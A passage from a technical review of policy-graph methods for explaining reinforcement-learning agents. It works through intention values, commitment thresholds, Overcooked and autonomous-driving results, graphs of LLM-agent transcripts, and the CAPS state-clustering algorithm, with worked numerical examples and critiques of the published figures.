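| near | 60 | docks 48, drifts to far 12 |
| far | 100 | reaches near 60, stays far 30, gets stuck 10 |
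| stuck | 100 | never docks |

From "near", the robot therefore docks with probability 0.8 and drifts to "far" with probability 0.2. From "far", it reaches "near" with probability 0.6, stays with 0.3 and gets stuck for good with 0.1. The desire is the state "near" with the action Dock. Since a stuck robot has an intention value of zero, the other two values satisfy

- I(near) = 0.8 + 0.2 × I(far)
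- I(far) = 0.6 × I(near) + 0.3 × I(far)

The second equation gives I(far) = 6/7 × I(near). Substituting this into the first gives I(near) = 28/29, or about 0.966, and I(far) = 24/29, or about 0.828.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues don't solve equations. Their algorithm starts from the desire and works backwards:

1. Set every intention value to zero.
2. For each state in S_d, take the probability of a_d there as the first increment and add it to that state's value.
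3. Multiply the increment by the probability of moving from each predecessor state to the current one, and add the result to the predecessor's value.
4. Repeat step 3 from each predecessor, using its new increment.
5. Drop any increment smaller than a stopping value ε, usually 0.0001.

If the predecessor is in S_d, the algorithm leaves out transitions that result from a_d, because taking a_d there already fulfils the desire. Including these transitions would make the result the expected number of times the agent fulfils the desire, which can be more than 1.

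For the docking robot, the algorithm first adds 0.8 to "near". It then passes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 back to "far". From there it passes 0.2 × 0.48 = 0.096 to "near", for the case where the robot drifts away and returns, and 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.144 to "far" itself, for the case where the robot stays there for a step. The totals are now 0.896 and 0.624. Because the robot can drift away and return any number of times, there is always another increment to add, and the algorithm would not stop without ε.

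| ε | I(near) | I(far) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.624 |
| 0.01 | 0.936 | 0.772 |
| 0.0001 | 0.963 | 0.823 |
| exact solution | 0.966 | 0.828 |

At the usual setting, the error is less than half a percentage point in this small graph, but it can be much larger in other graphs.

### The commitment threshold

An explanation shouldn't mention an intention that the agent will probably not carry out. The explainee therefore chooses a commitment threshold C, and the method attributes the intention to the agent only in states where I_d(s) is at least C. Two measures describe the result:

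- The attributed intention probability is the sum of P(s) over those states. It is the share of time for which the method can offer a purpose, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use it as a measure of interpretability.
- The expected intention is the average of I_d(s) over the same states, weighted by P(s). It is the probability that the agent will fulfil an intention once the method has attributed it, and they use it as a measure of reliability.

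With a threshold of 0.5, the method attributes the intention to dock in both "near" and "far". These states make up 160 of the 260 recorded steps, so the attributed intention probability is 0.62 and the expected intention is 0.88. With a threshold of 0.9, only "near" qualifies. The expected intention rises to 0.97, but the attributed intention probability falls to 0.23, and the method no longer gives a reason for the robot's actions when it is far from the dock. Above a threshold of 0.966, no state qualifies, so the method gives no reasons for any of the robot's actions.

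In any graph, raising the threshold removes the states with the lowest values, so the average over the remaining states can't fall, and the share of time they cover can't rise.

To score several desires together, the method uses the highest intention value in each state. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say that adding desires makes more behaviour interpretable without affecting reliability. That is true for each existing desire, but the combined average can fall if the new desire brings in states that only just pass the threshold. The measures also don't penalise trivial desires, so the explainee has to judge whether a desire is worth mentioning. For example, if we allow sets of actions, the desire "to take any action in any state" scores 1 on both measures.

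### Answering what, why and how

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues show how to use the values to answer three questions, with State 11 from the Simple layout as an example. In this state, the human-collaborating agent is holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup, and its partner is to the southwest. The threshold is 0.5.

To answer "What do you intend to do?", the method lists every desire whose value passes the threshold. In State 11, it lists only serving soup, which has a value of 0.505. A slightly more sceptical user, with a threshold of 0.51, would get no answer. The researchers attribute the low value to the partner, which is close to the dishes and often picks one up. The partner then can't get any soup and stops cooking because it is stuck with the dish, so the first agent often lets it serve.

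**Why this action?** The method calculates how much the action is expected to change the value of each attributed intention:

Σ P(s'|a,s) × I_d(s') − I_d(s)

The action Interact, which scoops the soup into the dish, raises the intention to serve by 0.08, so the method explains that the agent does it in order to serve. If the expected change isn't positive, the action may still be a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket. The method then reports the probability that the value will not fall, and the average value in those cases. If neither result is convincing for any desire, the method treats the action as unintentional.

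Outside S_d, a state's value is the average of the values that follow, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, so the expected increases and decreases across its actions cancel out when weighted the same way. Interact scores +0.08 in State 11 because the agent sometimes goes Up or Down instead. If the agent always took the best action there, that action would score exactly zero. Similarly, if our docking robot has only one action in "far", the average next value is 0.6 × 0.966 + 0.3 × 0.828 = 0.828, which is the value of "far" itself, so the expected change is zero. Only the gamble calculation is informative here. It gives a 90 percent chance that the value won't fall, with an average next value of 0.92 in those cases. An action can therefore matter to the goal and still have a small expected increase because the agent already takes it consistently.

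**How will you do it?** The simpler of two algorithms repeatedly moves to the next state with the highest intention value, until it reaches S_d. From State 11 it gives this plan:

| Step | Action | Intention value afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Interact (take the soup) | 0.82 |
| 2 | Right | 0.89 |
| 3 | Down | 1.0 |
| 4 | Interact (serve) | fulfilled |

The plan is optimistic because the algorithm picks the outcome with a value of 0.82 after the first Interact, while the average value is 0.505 + 0.08, or about 0.59. The predicted states also include an onion going into the pot during step 3, which would be the partner's action.

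The other algorithm randomly samples many possible futures from the graph. It counts a future as a failure if the intention value falls below the threshold, and as a success if the agent reaches a state where it could fulfil the desire. This overstates success slightly, because the agent may not take the action there. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm would count 86 percent of the docking robot's futures from "far" as successes, although the robot docks in only 83 percent.

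### What the measures found in Overcooked

The most explainable agent in the 2024 comparison was PPO Agent 1 in the Random 0 layout. Using three simple desires, a threshold of 0.5 and the simplest discretiser (D1), the method attributed an intention to this agent 77 percent of the time. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report that the agent fulfilled these intentions with 91 percent certainty.

The 91 percent is an average of values calculated from the graph, and those values can be wrong if the grouping of states has broken the Markov property. Counting how often the agent follows through in newly recorded episodes would be a stronger test.

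In the Simple layout, one agent of each trained pair specialised in serving and the other in cooking. The method attributed intentions to the serving agents only about 15 percent of the time, because they seemed idle for most of the episode. In Random 0, the agents on the left can't reach the pots or the service counter, so they never had any of the three intentions. The researchers suggest adding desires these agents could fulfil, such as putting an onion on the dividing counter. A low score can therefore mean the explainee has tested the wrong desires.

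Plotting the intention values over an episode helps to find periods when the agent has no attributed intention or doesn't fulfil one. In one run of Random 0, the human-collaborating agent had no attributed intention from about step 200 to step 280, when both pots were full of soup and its partner wasn't passing it a dish. From about step 300, it stood next to the service counter holding soup but didn't serve it. Instead, it kept turning and interacting with an onion that its partner had left on the dividing counter. The recording used to build the graph didn't include this situation. The gap between intention and outcome revealed a likely fault in the agent, which the researchers suspect had learned to keep the counter clear and had never encountered an onion there while carrying soup.

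### When every state has the same value

The definition has a weakness that the docking example doesn't show. If the robot could never get stuck, and so could reach the dock from every state, both exact values would be 1.

This holds for any finite graph in which the agent can fulfil the desire from every state. There is then some p greater than zero such that, from any state, the agent has at least probability p of fulfilling the desire within a fixed number of steps. The probability of failing k times in a row is therefore at most (1−p)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows. This is true however small p is, so a robot that waits beside the dock and docks in only one step out of a hundred has the same exact value as one that docks at once.

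If all values were 1, the method would attribute every desire in every state, no action would raise any value, and the "how" algorithm would have no basis for choosing among next states. Values can differ only because of dead ends or ε. Some dead ends are real, like getting stuck. Others come from the recording, since an abstract state that appears only at the end of an episode has no recorded way out.

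An agent that lets its partner serve one soup will usually serve another later, and the definition counts that too. State 11's value can therefore be as low as 0.505 only if ε has removed many of the longer routes, or if they run into dead ends. The paper instead takes the value to mean that the agent gives up serving 49.5 percent of the time.

In Simple, the random agent's expected intention is high, but the method attributes an intention to it less than 0.1 percent of the time. This low rate is sensible for an agent without a purpose, but it probably depends on ε, because random movement spreads the probability over a huge number of paths. The agent sometimes fulfils the desires, so in a graph without dead ends its exact intention values would all be 1.

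The algorithm applies ε to each path separately, so ε is a poor substitute for a time limit. The robot that docks in one step out of a hundred still scores 0.99 with ε at 0.0001, because there is only one path of each length and its probability shrinks slowly. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe intentions as desires that we expect the agent to accomplish "(soon)", but the formula doesn't include time. Adding a deadline of ten steps would give this robot a docking probability of about 0.10, compared with almost 1 for a robot that stays near the dock and docks four times out of five.

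### Do finer groupings lose more to ε?

Splitting a state usually lowers the computed intention values, because it divides the same probability among more paths and the algorithm drops paths whose probability is too low. Suppose a robot always walks straight to its goal, so its intention value is 1 at any distance. The designer then adds a predicate for a lamp that switches on or off at random at every step. Each additional step doubles the number of paths and halves the probability of each. At 13 steps from the goal, each path has a probability of 0.00012, and together they still add up to 1. At 14 steps, each has a probability of 0.00006, so the algorithm drops all of them and the value falls to 0, even though the robot's behaviour hasn't changed.

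We can also check this with the onion-carrying robot in the corridor. After it drops one onion in the pot, it is certain to deliver another eventually, so the exact value is 1 under every grouping considered here.

| Grouping | Wheels slip one move in five | Wheels never slip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *hand*, *place* (6 states) | 0.950 | 0.995 |
| *hand*, exact cell (10 states) | 0.927 | 1 |

When the wheels can slip, the finer grouping loses 7 percent of the probability and the coarser one loses 5 percent. If the wheels never slip, the finer grouping loses less, because knowing the exact cell makes every step certain, while the coarser graph still allows crossings of many different lengths. So a finer grouping loses less if its extra detail makes the path more predictable.

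The published examples may show the same effect. State 11, which has a value of 0.505, comes from a graph that includes facts about the partner. With the simplest discretiser, which leaves those facts out, the matching situation has a value of 0.82. The partner's position may matter there, as the researchers argue, but the finer graph may also have lost more to ε. The two values alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

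Designers can avoid the problem by solving the equations exactly, as in the docking example, and adding a deadline if they want nearby goals to count for more. Otherwise, they should at least repeat the calculation with a smaller ε before comparing groupings by their intention measures.

### Wanting and being able to

Montese (2026) raises a different objection in *Explaining Agent Intentions*. The intention value combines how strongly the agent's choices favour a goal with how achievable the goal is, so an explainee can't tell which one made it high or low.

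A robot that always heads for its dock but breaks down on half of its trips has an intention value of 0.5. So does a robot that never breaks down but on half of its trips chooses to switch itself off before it arrives. The two robots have the same value even though an engineer would repair the first one's wheels and retrain the second.

Montese's reply is the potential intention, the highest intention value the agent could reach if it could choose all its actions until it fulfilled the desire. It is 0.5 for the robot that breaks down and 1 for the one that switches itself off. The difference between the potential and actual values shows how much the agent's own choices lower its intention value.

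In the docking example, the potential intention is 1 in "near", where the robot could always choose Dock. In "far" it is 6/7, or 0.857, if the robot has no better action there than the one it takes. The actual intention in "far" is 0.828, which is 0.172 short of certainty. The risk of getting stuck accounts for 0.143 of that gap, and the robot's tendency to drift away from the dock accounts for the other 0.029.

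Montese describes this as ongoing work. It can only consider actions that appear in the recording, and an action that succeeded the one time the agent tried it will look certain to succeed. Choosing the best action in every state tends to favor these lucky estimates, so the potential will often be too high where data is scarce. The potential also doesn't solve the problem from the previous sections. If the agent can reach the goal from everywhere, both the actual and the potential value are 1, even for the robot that docks in only one step out of a hundred.

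Montese also points out that current methods assume an agent pursues a single goal, or only the most probable of several. A car changing lanes may brake because another vehicle cuts in. The car is pursuing both the lane change and safety, and a full explanation would include the fact that safety took priority. Montese plans to use potential intentions to work out such priorities.

### What other definitions need to know about the agent

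Policy graphs need only a recording of the agent's behaviour. Other formal definitions of intention ask for more.

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, need the agent's policy itself, along with a complete Markov decision process for its surroundings. They compare the agent's probability of reaching an outcome with those of the best and worst possible policies:

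intention quotient = (P_agent − P_worst) / (P_best − P_worst)

A recording isn't enough to compute these numbers, since the best and worst policies may take actions that the agent never tried. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) uses the quotient to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. Unlike an ordinary user, an investigator in such a case may be able to demand access to the policy.

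*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses causal influence models, which are diagrams of how a decision affects other variables and, through them, what the agent values. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer its chosen action once another action guaranteed the same outcome. To apply this definition directly, we need to know the agent's beliefs about cause and effect and its utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. The paper's behavioural version needs neither, but we have to be able to change the environment and see whether the agent's policy changes in response. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent that had always found it at the end of the level. The agent ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin.

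## Where certainty and intentions favour different groupings

A grouping can make the agent's next action easy to predict and still hide what the agent is working towards. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore advise designers to use both certainty and intention measures, and to rely more on the intention measures as they refine the graph. They support this advice with a toy example about a traffic light.

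### The traffic light

Each new colour of the light is drawn at random, whatever the agent does, with a 45 percent chance of red, 50 percent of yellow and 5 percent of green. The agent can go up, left, down or right. Going up on green earns a reward, going up on red incurs a penalty, and nothing else affects the score. The agent follows an optimal policy of going up on green, going left on yellow, and picking left, down or right at random on red.

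Suppose a designer can afford only one yes-or-no predicate, *green* or *red*.

The *green* grouping merges yellow and red into one state, which the agent is in 95 percent of the time. In that state, the agent goes left 68 percent of the time, and down and right 16 percent each. The agent's action in the green state is certain. The average action entropy is about 1.15 bits.

With *red*, the red state has an action entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and the agent spends 45 percent of its time there. Yellow and green merge into one state, where the agent goes left ten times in eleven and up once, so the entropy is 0.44 bits. The time-weighted average is about 0.95 bits.

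The paper gives 0.89 and 0.71 instead. The red state alone contributes 0.71, so the calculation seems to have left out the merged state. With either set of values, *red* has the lower action entropy, yet it hides the only decision that earns a reward.

The paper's analysis ends there, but adding world entropy reverses the ranking. The table includes two other groupings for comparison, with the reward and the penalty assumed to be one point each.

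| Predicates | H_a | H_w | H | Surrogate's points per 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1.44 | 0 | 1.44 | −2.0 |
| *green* | 1.15 | 0.29 | 1.44 | 5.0 |
| *red* | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.95 | 0.5 |
| all three colours | 0.71 | 1.23 | 1.95 | 5.0 |

Total entropy is lower for *green* because green is rare, so the next state is nearly always "not green". But the other two rows show that total entropy is an unreliable guide to which graph explains the policy best. A graph with a single state, which explains nothing, ties with *green*, and the three-colour graph, which represents the policy exactly, ties with *red* for last place.

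These ties occur because the groupings reach the same minimum total H. The next colour has the same frequencies as the current one, so here H equals the joint entropy of the current abstract state and the action, which can't be lower than the entropy of the action alone, 1.44 bits. A grouping reaches this minimum whenever the action determines the abstract state, as it does with *green*, because the agent always goes up on green and never on any other colour.

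The example is a good argument against choosing a grouping by action entropy and, with the extra rows, by total entropy too. It doesn't rule out every measure that ignores intentions, though. A designer who ran the surrogate test would have noticed the problem, because the surrogate built on *red* goes up on only one green light in eleven and loses 91 percent of the reward.

### The same light, scored by intentions

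The obvious desire is to go up on green. With the predicate *green*, its intention value on green is 1. When the light isn't green, the value x satisfies

x = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × x

which gives x = 1. With the usual stopping value of 0.0001 the algorithm returns 0.998. The method therefore attributes the intention to the agent all the time, and both intention measures come out almost perfect.

This correctly predicts that the agent will go up at the next green light, but it doesn't explain what the agent does on yellow. The agent can't make the light change, so going left brings the reward no closer than any other action would. The exact expected change in the intention value is zero for every action. The algorithm's values are slightly low, which makes the change +0.0001, and the method, taken literally, counts any expected increase as a reason. The resulting explanation would be that the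 agent goes left on yellow "in order to go up on green". A user could dismiss so small a number, but the two summary measures don't reveal the problem.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues expect the intention measures to favour *green* over *red*, and at their usual settings they are right. With *red*, the desire to go up on green can't be expressed, and the nearest version is to go up when the light isn't red. The algorithm gives this desire a value of about 0.42 when the light isn't red and 0.37 when it is, so at a threshold of 0.5 the method attributes no intention.

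However, the low figures come from the stopping value, which discards the many long routes on which the agent waits through different sequences of red and not-red. The exact value is 1 in both states, because the agent is bound to go up eventually, so the two groupings tie when the values are computed exactly.

The difference between *green* and *red* is clear when the agent has a deadline. If it has ten steps, counting the present one, the value with *green* is 1 on green and 0.37 otherwise. With *red*, the values are 0.43 and 0.37. Only *green* then has a state in which an explainee could be at all confident that the agent is about to go up.

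### D1 to D4 on the intention curve

For the real comparison, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues went back to Overcooked and the four discretisers. They varied the commitment threshold and plotted the attributed intention probability against the expected intention, which gives one curve per discretiser. A larger area under the curve means a better trade-off between how much behaviour the method can interpret and how often the interpretation holds. For the human-collaborating agent, the results sit awkwardly beside the surrogate test:

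| Layout | Better on the intention curve | Surrogate test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | D1 and D2, the simpler ones | D4 loses 3 percent of the reward, D1 loses 24 percent |
| Random 1 | D2 and D4, which record what the partner holds | no rewards published |
| Random 0 | little difference | D3 and D4 match the original, D1 and D2 earn nothing |

In Random 1, the partner's item matters most at high thresholds. The researchers call the differences between the curves minimal but noticeable, so the preferences in the middle column are weak evidence. The differences in the last column are much larger. The researchers also remark that the Random 0 result is not what the surrogate rewards would suggest.

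Part of the disagreement in Simple may come from the stopping value, which tends to lower the intention values of graphs with more states. A deeper cause is probably that an intention value uses the recorded pairs of action and outcome, while a surrogate has to produce the outcomes itself. Suppose an agent reaches for a counter only when its partner has just put an onion there, and the grouping includes no information about the partner. The graph records that reaching for the counter usually yields an onion, and the intention value reflects that success rate. The surrogate reaches just as often but at the wrong moments, so it gets no onion.

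If that is what happened in Random 0, the D1 graph may describe fairly well how often the original agent gets its soup served, but leave out what the agent has to notice to do it. A user who only wants to know what the agent is trying to do might accept that omission, but a user who wants to predict what it would do with a different partner should not.

Explanations from the coarser graph can also offer weaker reasons for an action. When the agent stands with a dish in front of finished soup, the action Interact raises the intention to serve by only 0.01 with D1, compared with 0.08 in the graph that includes the partner. The action therefore appears to matter less with D1, even though the agent appears more committed.

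In Unident_s, where the partner did all the work, the intention measures are more informative. Plots for the individual desires show that the human-collaborating agent was never in a state where it could fulfil any of the three desires, which the surrogate test does not show.

### Why a random agent looks reliable

The random agent hardly ever has an attributed intention, but its expected intention is high because the method averages intention values only over states where the value is at least C. The average can't be below C, so at a threshold of 0.5, any agent with even one qualifying state scores at least 0.5. For a random agent, the qualifying states are those where it will probably reach the goal by chance. For example, if the agent is holding soup and boxed into a corner with the service counter in front of it, most of its moves leave it in place, and one action in six is Interact.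 Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest that the confined space in Random 0 makes such accidental successes easier.

Expected intention is therefore not very informative unless it is reported with the attributed intention probability. The curve combines the two, and the random agent does badly on it in every layout, with a very small area underneath. This is an advantage over the surrogate test, which the random agent's graphs passed easily.

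### Revising a graph

A designer can use the measures to see that a graph is poor, but not to see what to change. To find what to change, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues plot the intention values at each step of an episode and look for two kinds of stretch. If no new episodes are available, the designer can sample one from the graph.

In some stretches, no intention passes the threshold. Either the agent has no desire at that point, or it has one the explainee hasn't listed. The explainee can try adding a new desire to the list.

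In other cases, an intention is high but the agent doesn't fulfil it for a long time, or the value drops. The agent may be prioritising a conflicting intention, pursuing an unlisted desire or behaving irrationally. The discretiser may also have merged two situations in which the agent wants different things, in which case the remedy is a new predicate.

The researchers demonstrate this on a 400-step run of the human-collaborating agent in Random 0. Between steps 40 and 70, the agent has a high intention to cook in both pots but uses only one. Both plans require an onion, so they are identical until the last move, when the agent goes either up or right. Over the whole run, it alternates between the pots in no particular order. No predicate will fix this, so the researchers suggest improving the agent itself by having it prefer a pot that isn't already cooking.

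The long wait for a dish and the soup that the agent never served, both already mentioned, come later in this run and seem to be connected. While the agent waited, its partner kept putting onions on the counter, which probably created the situation that later confused the agent. The proposed remedy is again to retrain the agent, this time on cases like this one.

So the procedure's most useful results in this run were about the agent. The example ends with the diagnosis and doesn't show a revised graph scoring better than the original.

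### A full revision on driving data

*Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Montese, 2024) describes a completed revision, using the nuScenes recordings of city driving. The first version had six desires, such as stopping at a traffic light and steering away from obstacles. With the discretiser that expressed them best, the method could attribute an intention only 32 percent of the time, and the expected intention was 84 percent.

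The car was nearly always in a state where it could fulfil the desire to avoid obstacles, but it seldom did. The problem was the predicate, which counted everything in the front camera's view, including parked cars and people on the pavement. Montese limited the predicate to objects within 12 metres, left out parked bicycles, and rewrote the list of desires to include keeping to a lane, turning, waiting and yielding.

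For another desire, to move off from a stop sign when the way is clear, the car took a suitable action in only 26 percent of the frames where it could have. Drivers usually pause at the line, so Montese added a new predicate, *IdleTime*, which records how long the car has been standing. Requiring some idle time raised the figure to 36 percent. In most of the remaining frames the car kept waiting, perhaps for cross traffic that the front camera predicates don't capture.

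After the revision, the method attributed an intention 81 percent of the time, with an expected intention of 95 percent. *IdleTime* contributed very little to this, since the same discretiser reached 80.9 percent without it and 81.2 percent with it. The rest of the gain came from the new desires and the distance limit, and much of it probably came from one desire, "lane keeping". A car fulfils this desire if it is moving forward in its lane, isn't about to turn, and then goes straight, accelerates or brakes. About 74 percent of nuScenes scenes are straightforward driving. Telling a user that a car in such a scene intends to stay in its lane is correct but explains little.

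The revision also increased the graph's uncertainty. For the discretiser without *IdleTime*, total entropy rose from 2.48 to 2.62 bits and action entropy from 1.30 to 1.34 bits. A designer who accepted only changes that lower entropy would have rejected the revision.

The final discretisers disagree in the same way. D0b has eight predicates, including speed, steering and the presence of traffic lights. D1b adds pedestrians, two-wheelers and the car's progress along the block, and D2b adds *IdleTime*. (These are not the D1 and D2 of Overcooked.)

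| | D0b | D1b | D2b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract states | 936 | 2,153 | 2,442 |
| H_a | 1.48 | 1.34 | 1.33 |
| H_w | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| H | 2.58 | 2.62 | 2.63 |
| Attributed intention probability | 69.9% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Expected intention | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Time with an unsafe intention | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

D0b has the lowest total entropy, and D2b has the best intention measures. Montese's thesis leaves the choice to the explainee, with D0b suited to those who care more about predicting actions and surroundings and D2b to those who care more about capturing intentions. It also notes that D1b and D2b do well on both.

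The thesis gives that last remark too little weight. Moving from D0b to D1b raises total entropy by only 0.04 bits and makes another 11 percent of the driving interpretable. Action entropy is also lower for the richer discretisers, so certainty about the driver doesn't conflict with knowledge of the driver's intentions here. D0b has lower total entropy only because it ignores pedestrians, which leaves out the uncertainty about when one will appear. Some of the fall in action entropy may be an artefact of sparse data, since D2b averages only about 14 frames per state, compared with about 36 for D0b.

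The intention scores aren't a neutral comparison either. D0b has no predicate for pedestrians, so it can't express the desire to let one cross or the unsafe desire to ignore one. Its lower score partly reflects what the designer left out. D0b's graph has the lowest entropy, but it would be close to useless to someone checking the car for dangerous driving.

### Reading the 2025 driving results

The eleven predicates that Montese and colleagues used in 2025 are those of D1b, defined more strictly. An object, for instance, now has to be at least 60 percent visible and mustn't be a parked car. At a threshold of 0.5 they report:

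| Desires | Attributed intention probability | Expected intention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |

They conclude that a significant portion of the car's behaviour is interpretable. In the unsafe row, the car has an unsafe intention 6 percent of the time and usually fulfils it. This does not necessarily mean that it meant to drive dangerously, because the safe and unsafe rows overlap. Including unsafe intentions adds only 0.3 points to the coverage of safe ones, so the car also has a safe intention about 95 percent of the time that it has an unsafe one. For example, a car going straight along its lane at medium speed with a pedestrian ahead can fulfil "lane keeping" and "ignore pedestrians" with the same action.

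An unsafe intention may mean little, as the stop signs show. In daytime scenes the car intends to approach a stop sign properly 2.6 percent of the time and to ignore one 3.6 percent of the time, with expected intentions of 84 and 90 percent respectively. Both desires apply whenever the car is moving near a stop sign with no traffic light. Braking or stopping fulfils the first, and any other action fulfils the second. Each frame lasts half a second, so a car that rolls for one frame and then brakes has fulfilled both, and the 90 percent doesn't mean that the car ran nine in ten stop signs.

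Neither intention ever appears at night. Montese and colleagues suggest this could be due to limits in the car's vision, errors in the labels, or a route without stop signs. The last is the most likely, because the two desires together cover every action and, according to the 2024 thesis, the discretiser finds stop signs on the map without using the camera. If both values are zero, the car probably never drove past a mapped stop sign after dark.

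In one scene, the method failed to give a reason that would have been obvious to any passenger. The car was changing lanes and braked almost to a halt when another vehicle cut in without signalling. In that state, the method attributed to the car an intention to change lane to the right, with a value of 0.59. Its best explanation for the braking was a 20 percent chance of raising the intention to change lane to the *left* by 0.008. Accelerating to the right had the same chance of raising the intention to change lane to the right by 0.411. The explanation could not include avoiding a collision because nobody had listed that as a desire. Montese and colleagues rightly conclude that the list needs extending, but a user who didn't already know what had happened might not notice that anything was missing.

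### Where hand-made predicates run out

The driving graph was built from data in which people had already labelled the objects in each scene, using 23 categories, and mapped the streets. With raw camera images, a designer would need a recognition system to decide whether "pedestrian nearby" is true, and its mistakes would enter the graph unnoticed. Even with the labels, the predicates and desires required extensive knowledge of driving, which Montese's thesis lists as a main limitation.

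Chess, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also name as a hard case, has the opposite problem. Every fact about the board is known exactly, but there are far too many positions. A grouping with few enough states for them to recur has to merge positions where a move wins with positions where it loses, perhaps because one pawn is a square further forward.

Agents built on language models raise both difficulties. They write text and call tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, and each choice can depend on anything in the transcript so far. If the whole transcript is the state, no state occurs twice, as with the corridor robot's battery charge. If the designer drops the history, an agent about to try a repair for the first time looks the same as one that has failed at it five times.

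Since late 2025, several groups have turned such transcripts into graphs, mostly to train agents or find their errors. The graphs differ in how much they merge steps. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) merges none, giving every step its own node with a summary of the reasoning and the action, and draws edges for the dependencies between steps. That suits an engineer tracing one failure. But no node is visited more than once, so there are no frequencies to count, and the graph can't support statements about what the agent tends to do.

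*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) adds a coarser layer for software agents. It marks the phases of problem-solving in each run and summarises how agents move between them, so that users can compare successful and failed runs. Users can still open any node to read the thoughts, actions and observations behind it.

Other methods merge steps across runs. In *Back to the Definition* (2026), the state includes everything the agent has written up to that step. Two states become one node if their text matches exactly or, for raw transcripts, if their similarity score passes a threshold. A high threshold leaves most nodes with a single visit, while a low one can merge two long transcripts that differ only in whether the last test passed. *TraceGraph* (2026) matches steps by the action taken and the observation that came back, and pools the runs of different models on the same task.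 It then uses the outcomes of the runs to mark regions of the graph as traps. This is good for finding where agents get stuck, but a node defined by the latest action and observation may hide what led up to them.

The method closest to a hand-made discretiser is in *From Experience to Strategy* (2025). People design a small set of states that represent decision points, such as what the agent knows and what information it can get, and a language model assigns each run to a path through them. The explainee can read the states but depends on the language model to apply them correctly. *WebClipper* (2026) also uses a language model, to split what a web agent reads into separate pieces of information and link each action to the pieces it relied on. This keeps only the relevant part of the history, provided the model identifies it correctly.

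*Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) builds its graph with distinct actions as nodes, in the order they occurred, instead of states. It treats the state as too hard to estimate because an observer sees only part of the situation. Such a graph can help flag a likely error before the agent acts, but it cannot represent a desire, which requires a described state as well as an action.

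Better state grouping may not be enough to explain language-model agents. Montese (2026) asks whether their purposes can always be explained reliably, because language models learn to predict the next token, which in Montese's view weakens the causal link between a model's input and its actions.

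## Algorithms that group states automatically

Hand-made predicates require knowledge of the task, and a designer can still leave out the one that matters, as happened with the Overcooked surrogates. Several algorithms instead form the groups from data. They differ mainly in what the states in a group must share: the agent's action, its expected reward, the features its policy responds to, or the routes out of the group. That choice largely determines which questions users can answer with the finished graph.

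### A clustering tree over states, actions and values

*CAPS* (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries; McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) builds a policy graph from fewer than 500 recorded steps. For each step it stores the state s, the action, the next state, the entropy of the policy in s, and the value v(s), which is the discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards. The entropy and the value come from the trained agent, so the method needs access to the agent as well as a recording of its behaviour.

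CLTree clusters recorded states by training a decision tree to separate them from artificial points scattered evenly over the same space. The tree's splits follow the edges of regions where recorded states are dense, and these regions become the clusters. Limiting the tree to fewer levels merges neighbouring clusters, so a user can get a smaller or larger graph without running the algorithm again.

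McCalmon and colleagues cluster states with a tree that can use the action and the value as well as the state because, they note, similar states don't always have similar actions or values.

To choose the height, CAPS minimises the sum of three terms:

value score + average of H(c) over the clusters + α × number of clusters

H(c) is the action entropy of cluster c. CAPS takes a plain average, without weighting by time, so a cluster the agent rarely visits counts as much as a common one. The designer sets α, the penalty on size. The value score is the average over the clusters of

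(V(c) − V_est(c))², where V_est(c) = γ Σ P(c'|c) V(c')

Here V(c) is the mean value of the recorded states in c, γ is the discount factor, and P(c'|c) is the share of steps from c that lead to c'. If the graph's transitions are right, a cluster's value should be consistent with the values of the clusters that follow it. As printed, however, the formula omits the reward for the step, which is part of v(s). In a task with only occasional rewards, this produces a large error at the cluster where the agent receives a reward.

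### Moving up one level of the tree

We can try the formula on the onion-carrying robot, using its 240-step recording and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the tree splits first on whether the robot holds an onion, then on its action. At full height it has four clusters:

| Cluster | Steps | V | V_est |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| onion, going Right | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| onion, taking Use | 20 | 1.40 | 0.49 |
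| empty, going Left | 100 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| empty, taking Use | 20 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The second row has the large error because dropping the onion earns the missing reward of 1. One level up, only the split on the onion remains. The "onion" cluster has a value of 1.09 and an estimate of 0.90, and the "empty" cluster has a value of 0.58 and an estimate of 0.60.

| | Four clusters | Two clusters |
| --- | --- | --- |
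| Value score | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Average entropy | 0 | 0.65 |
| Size penalty | 4α | 2α |
| Total | 0.21 + 4α | 0.67 + 2α |

CAPS would keep the four clusters if α is below about 0.23 and merge them otherwise. So the designer still decides how much detail the user sees by setting α, which is hard to interpret.

Merging the clusters improves the value score, even though the merged graph doesn't show when the robot takes Use. Restoring the missing reward lowers both scores but doesn't change their order (0.010 for four clusters and 0.0003 for two). With a single cluster, the corrected score would be zero. Like low world entropy, a low value score can simply mean that the graph describes very little. But in McCalmon and colleagues' tests, the value score and the entropy both fell as the graph grew, and CAPS picked the point where extra nodes no longer improved the scores enough to justify a larger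 graph.

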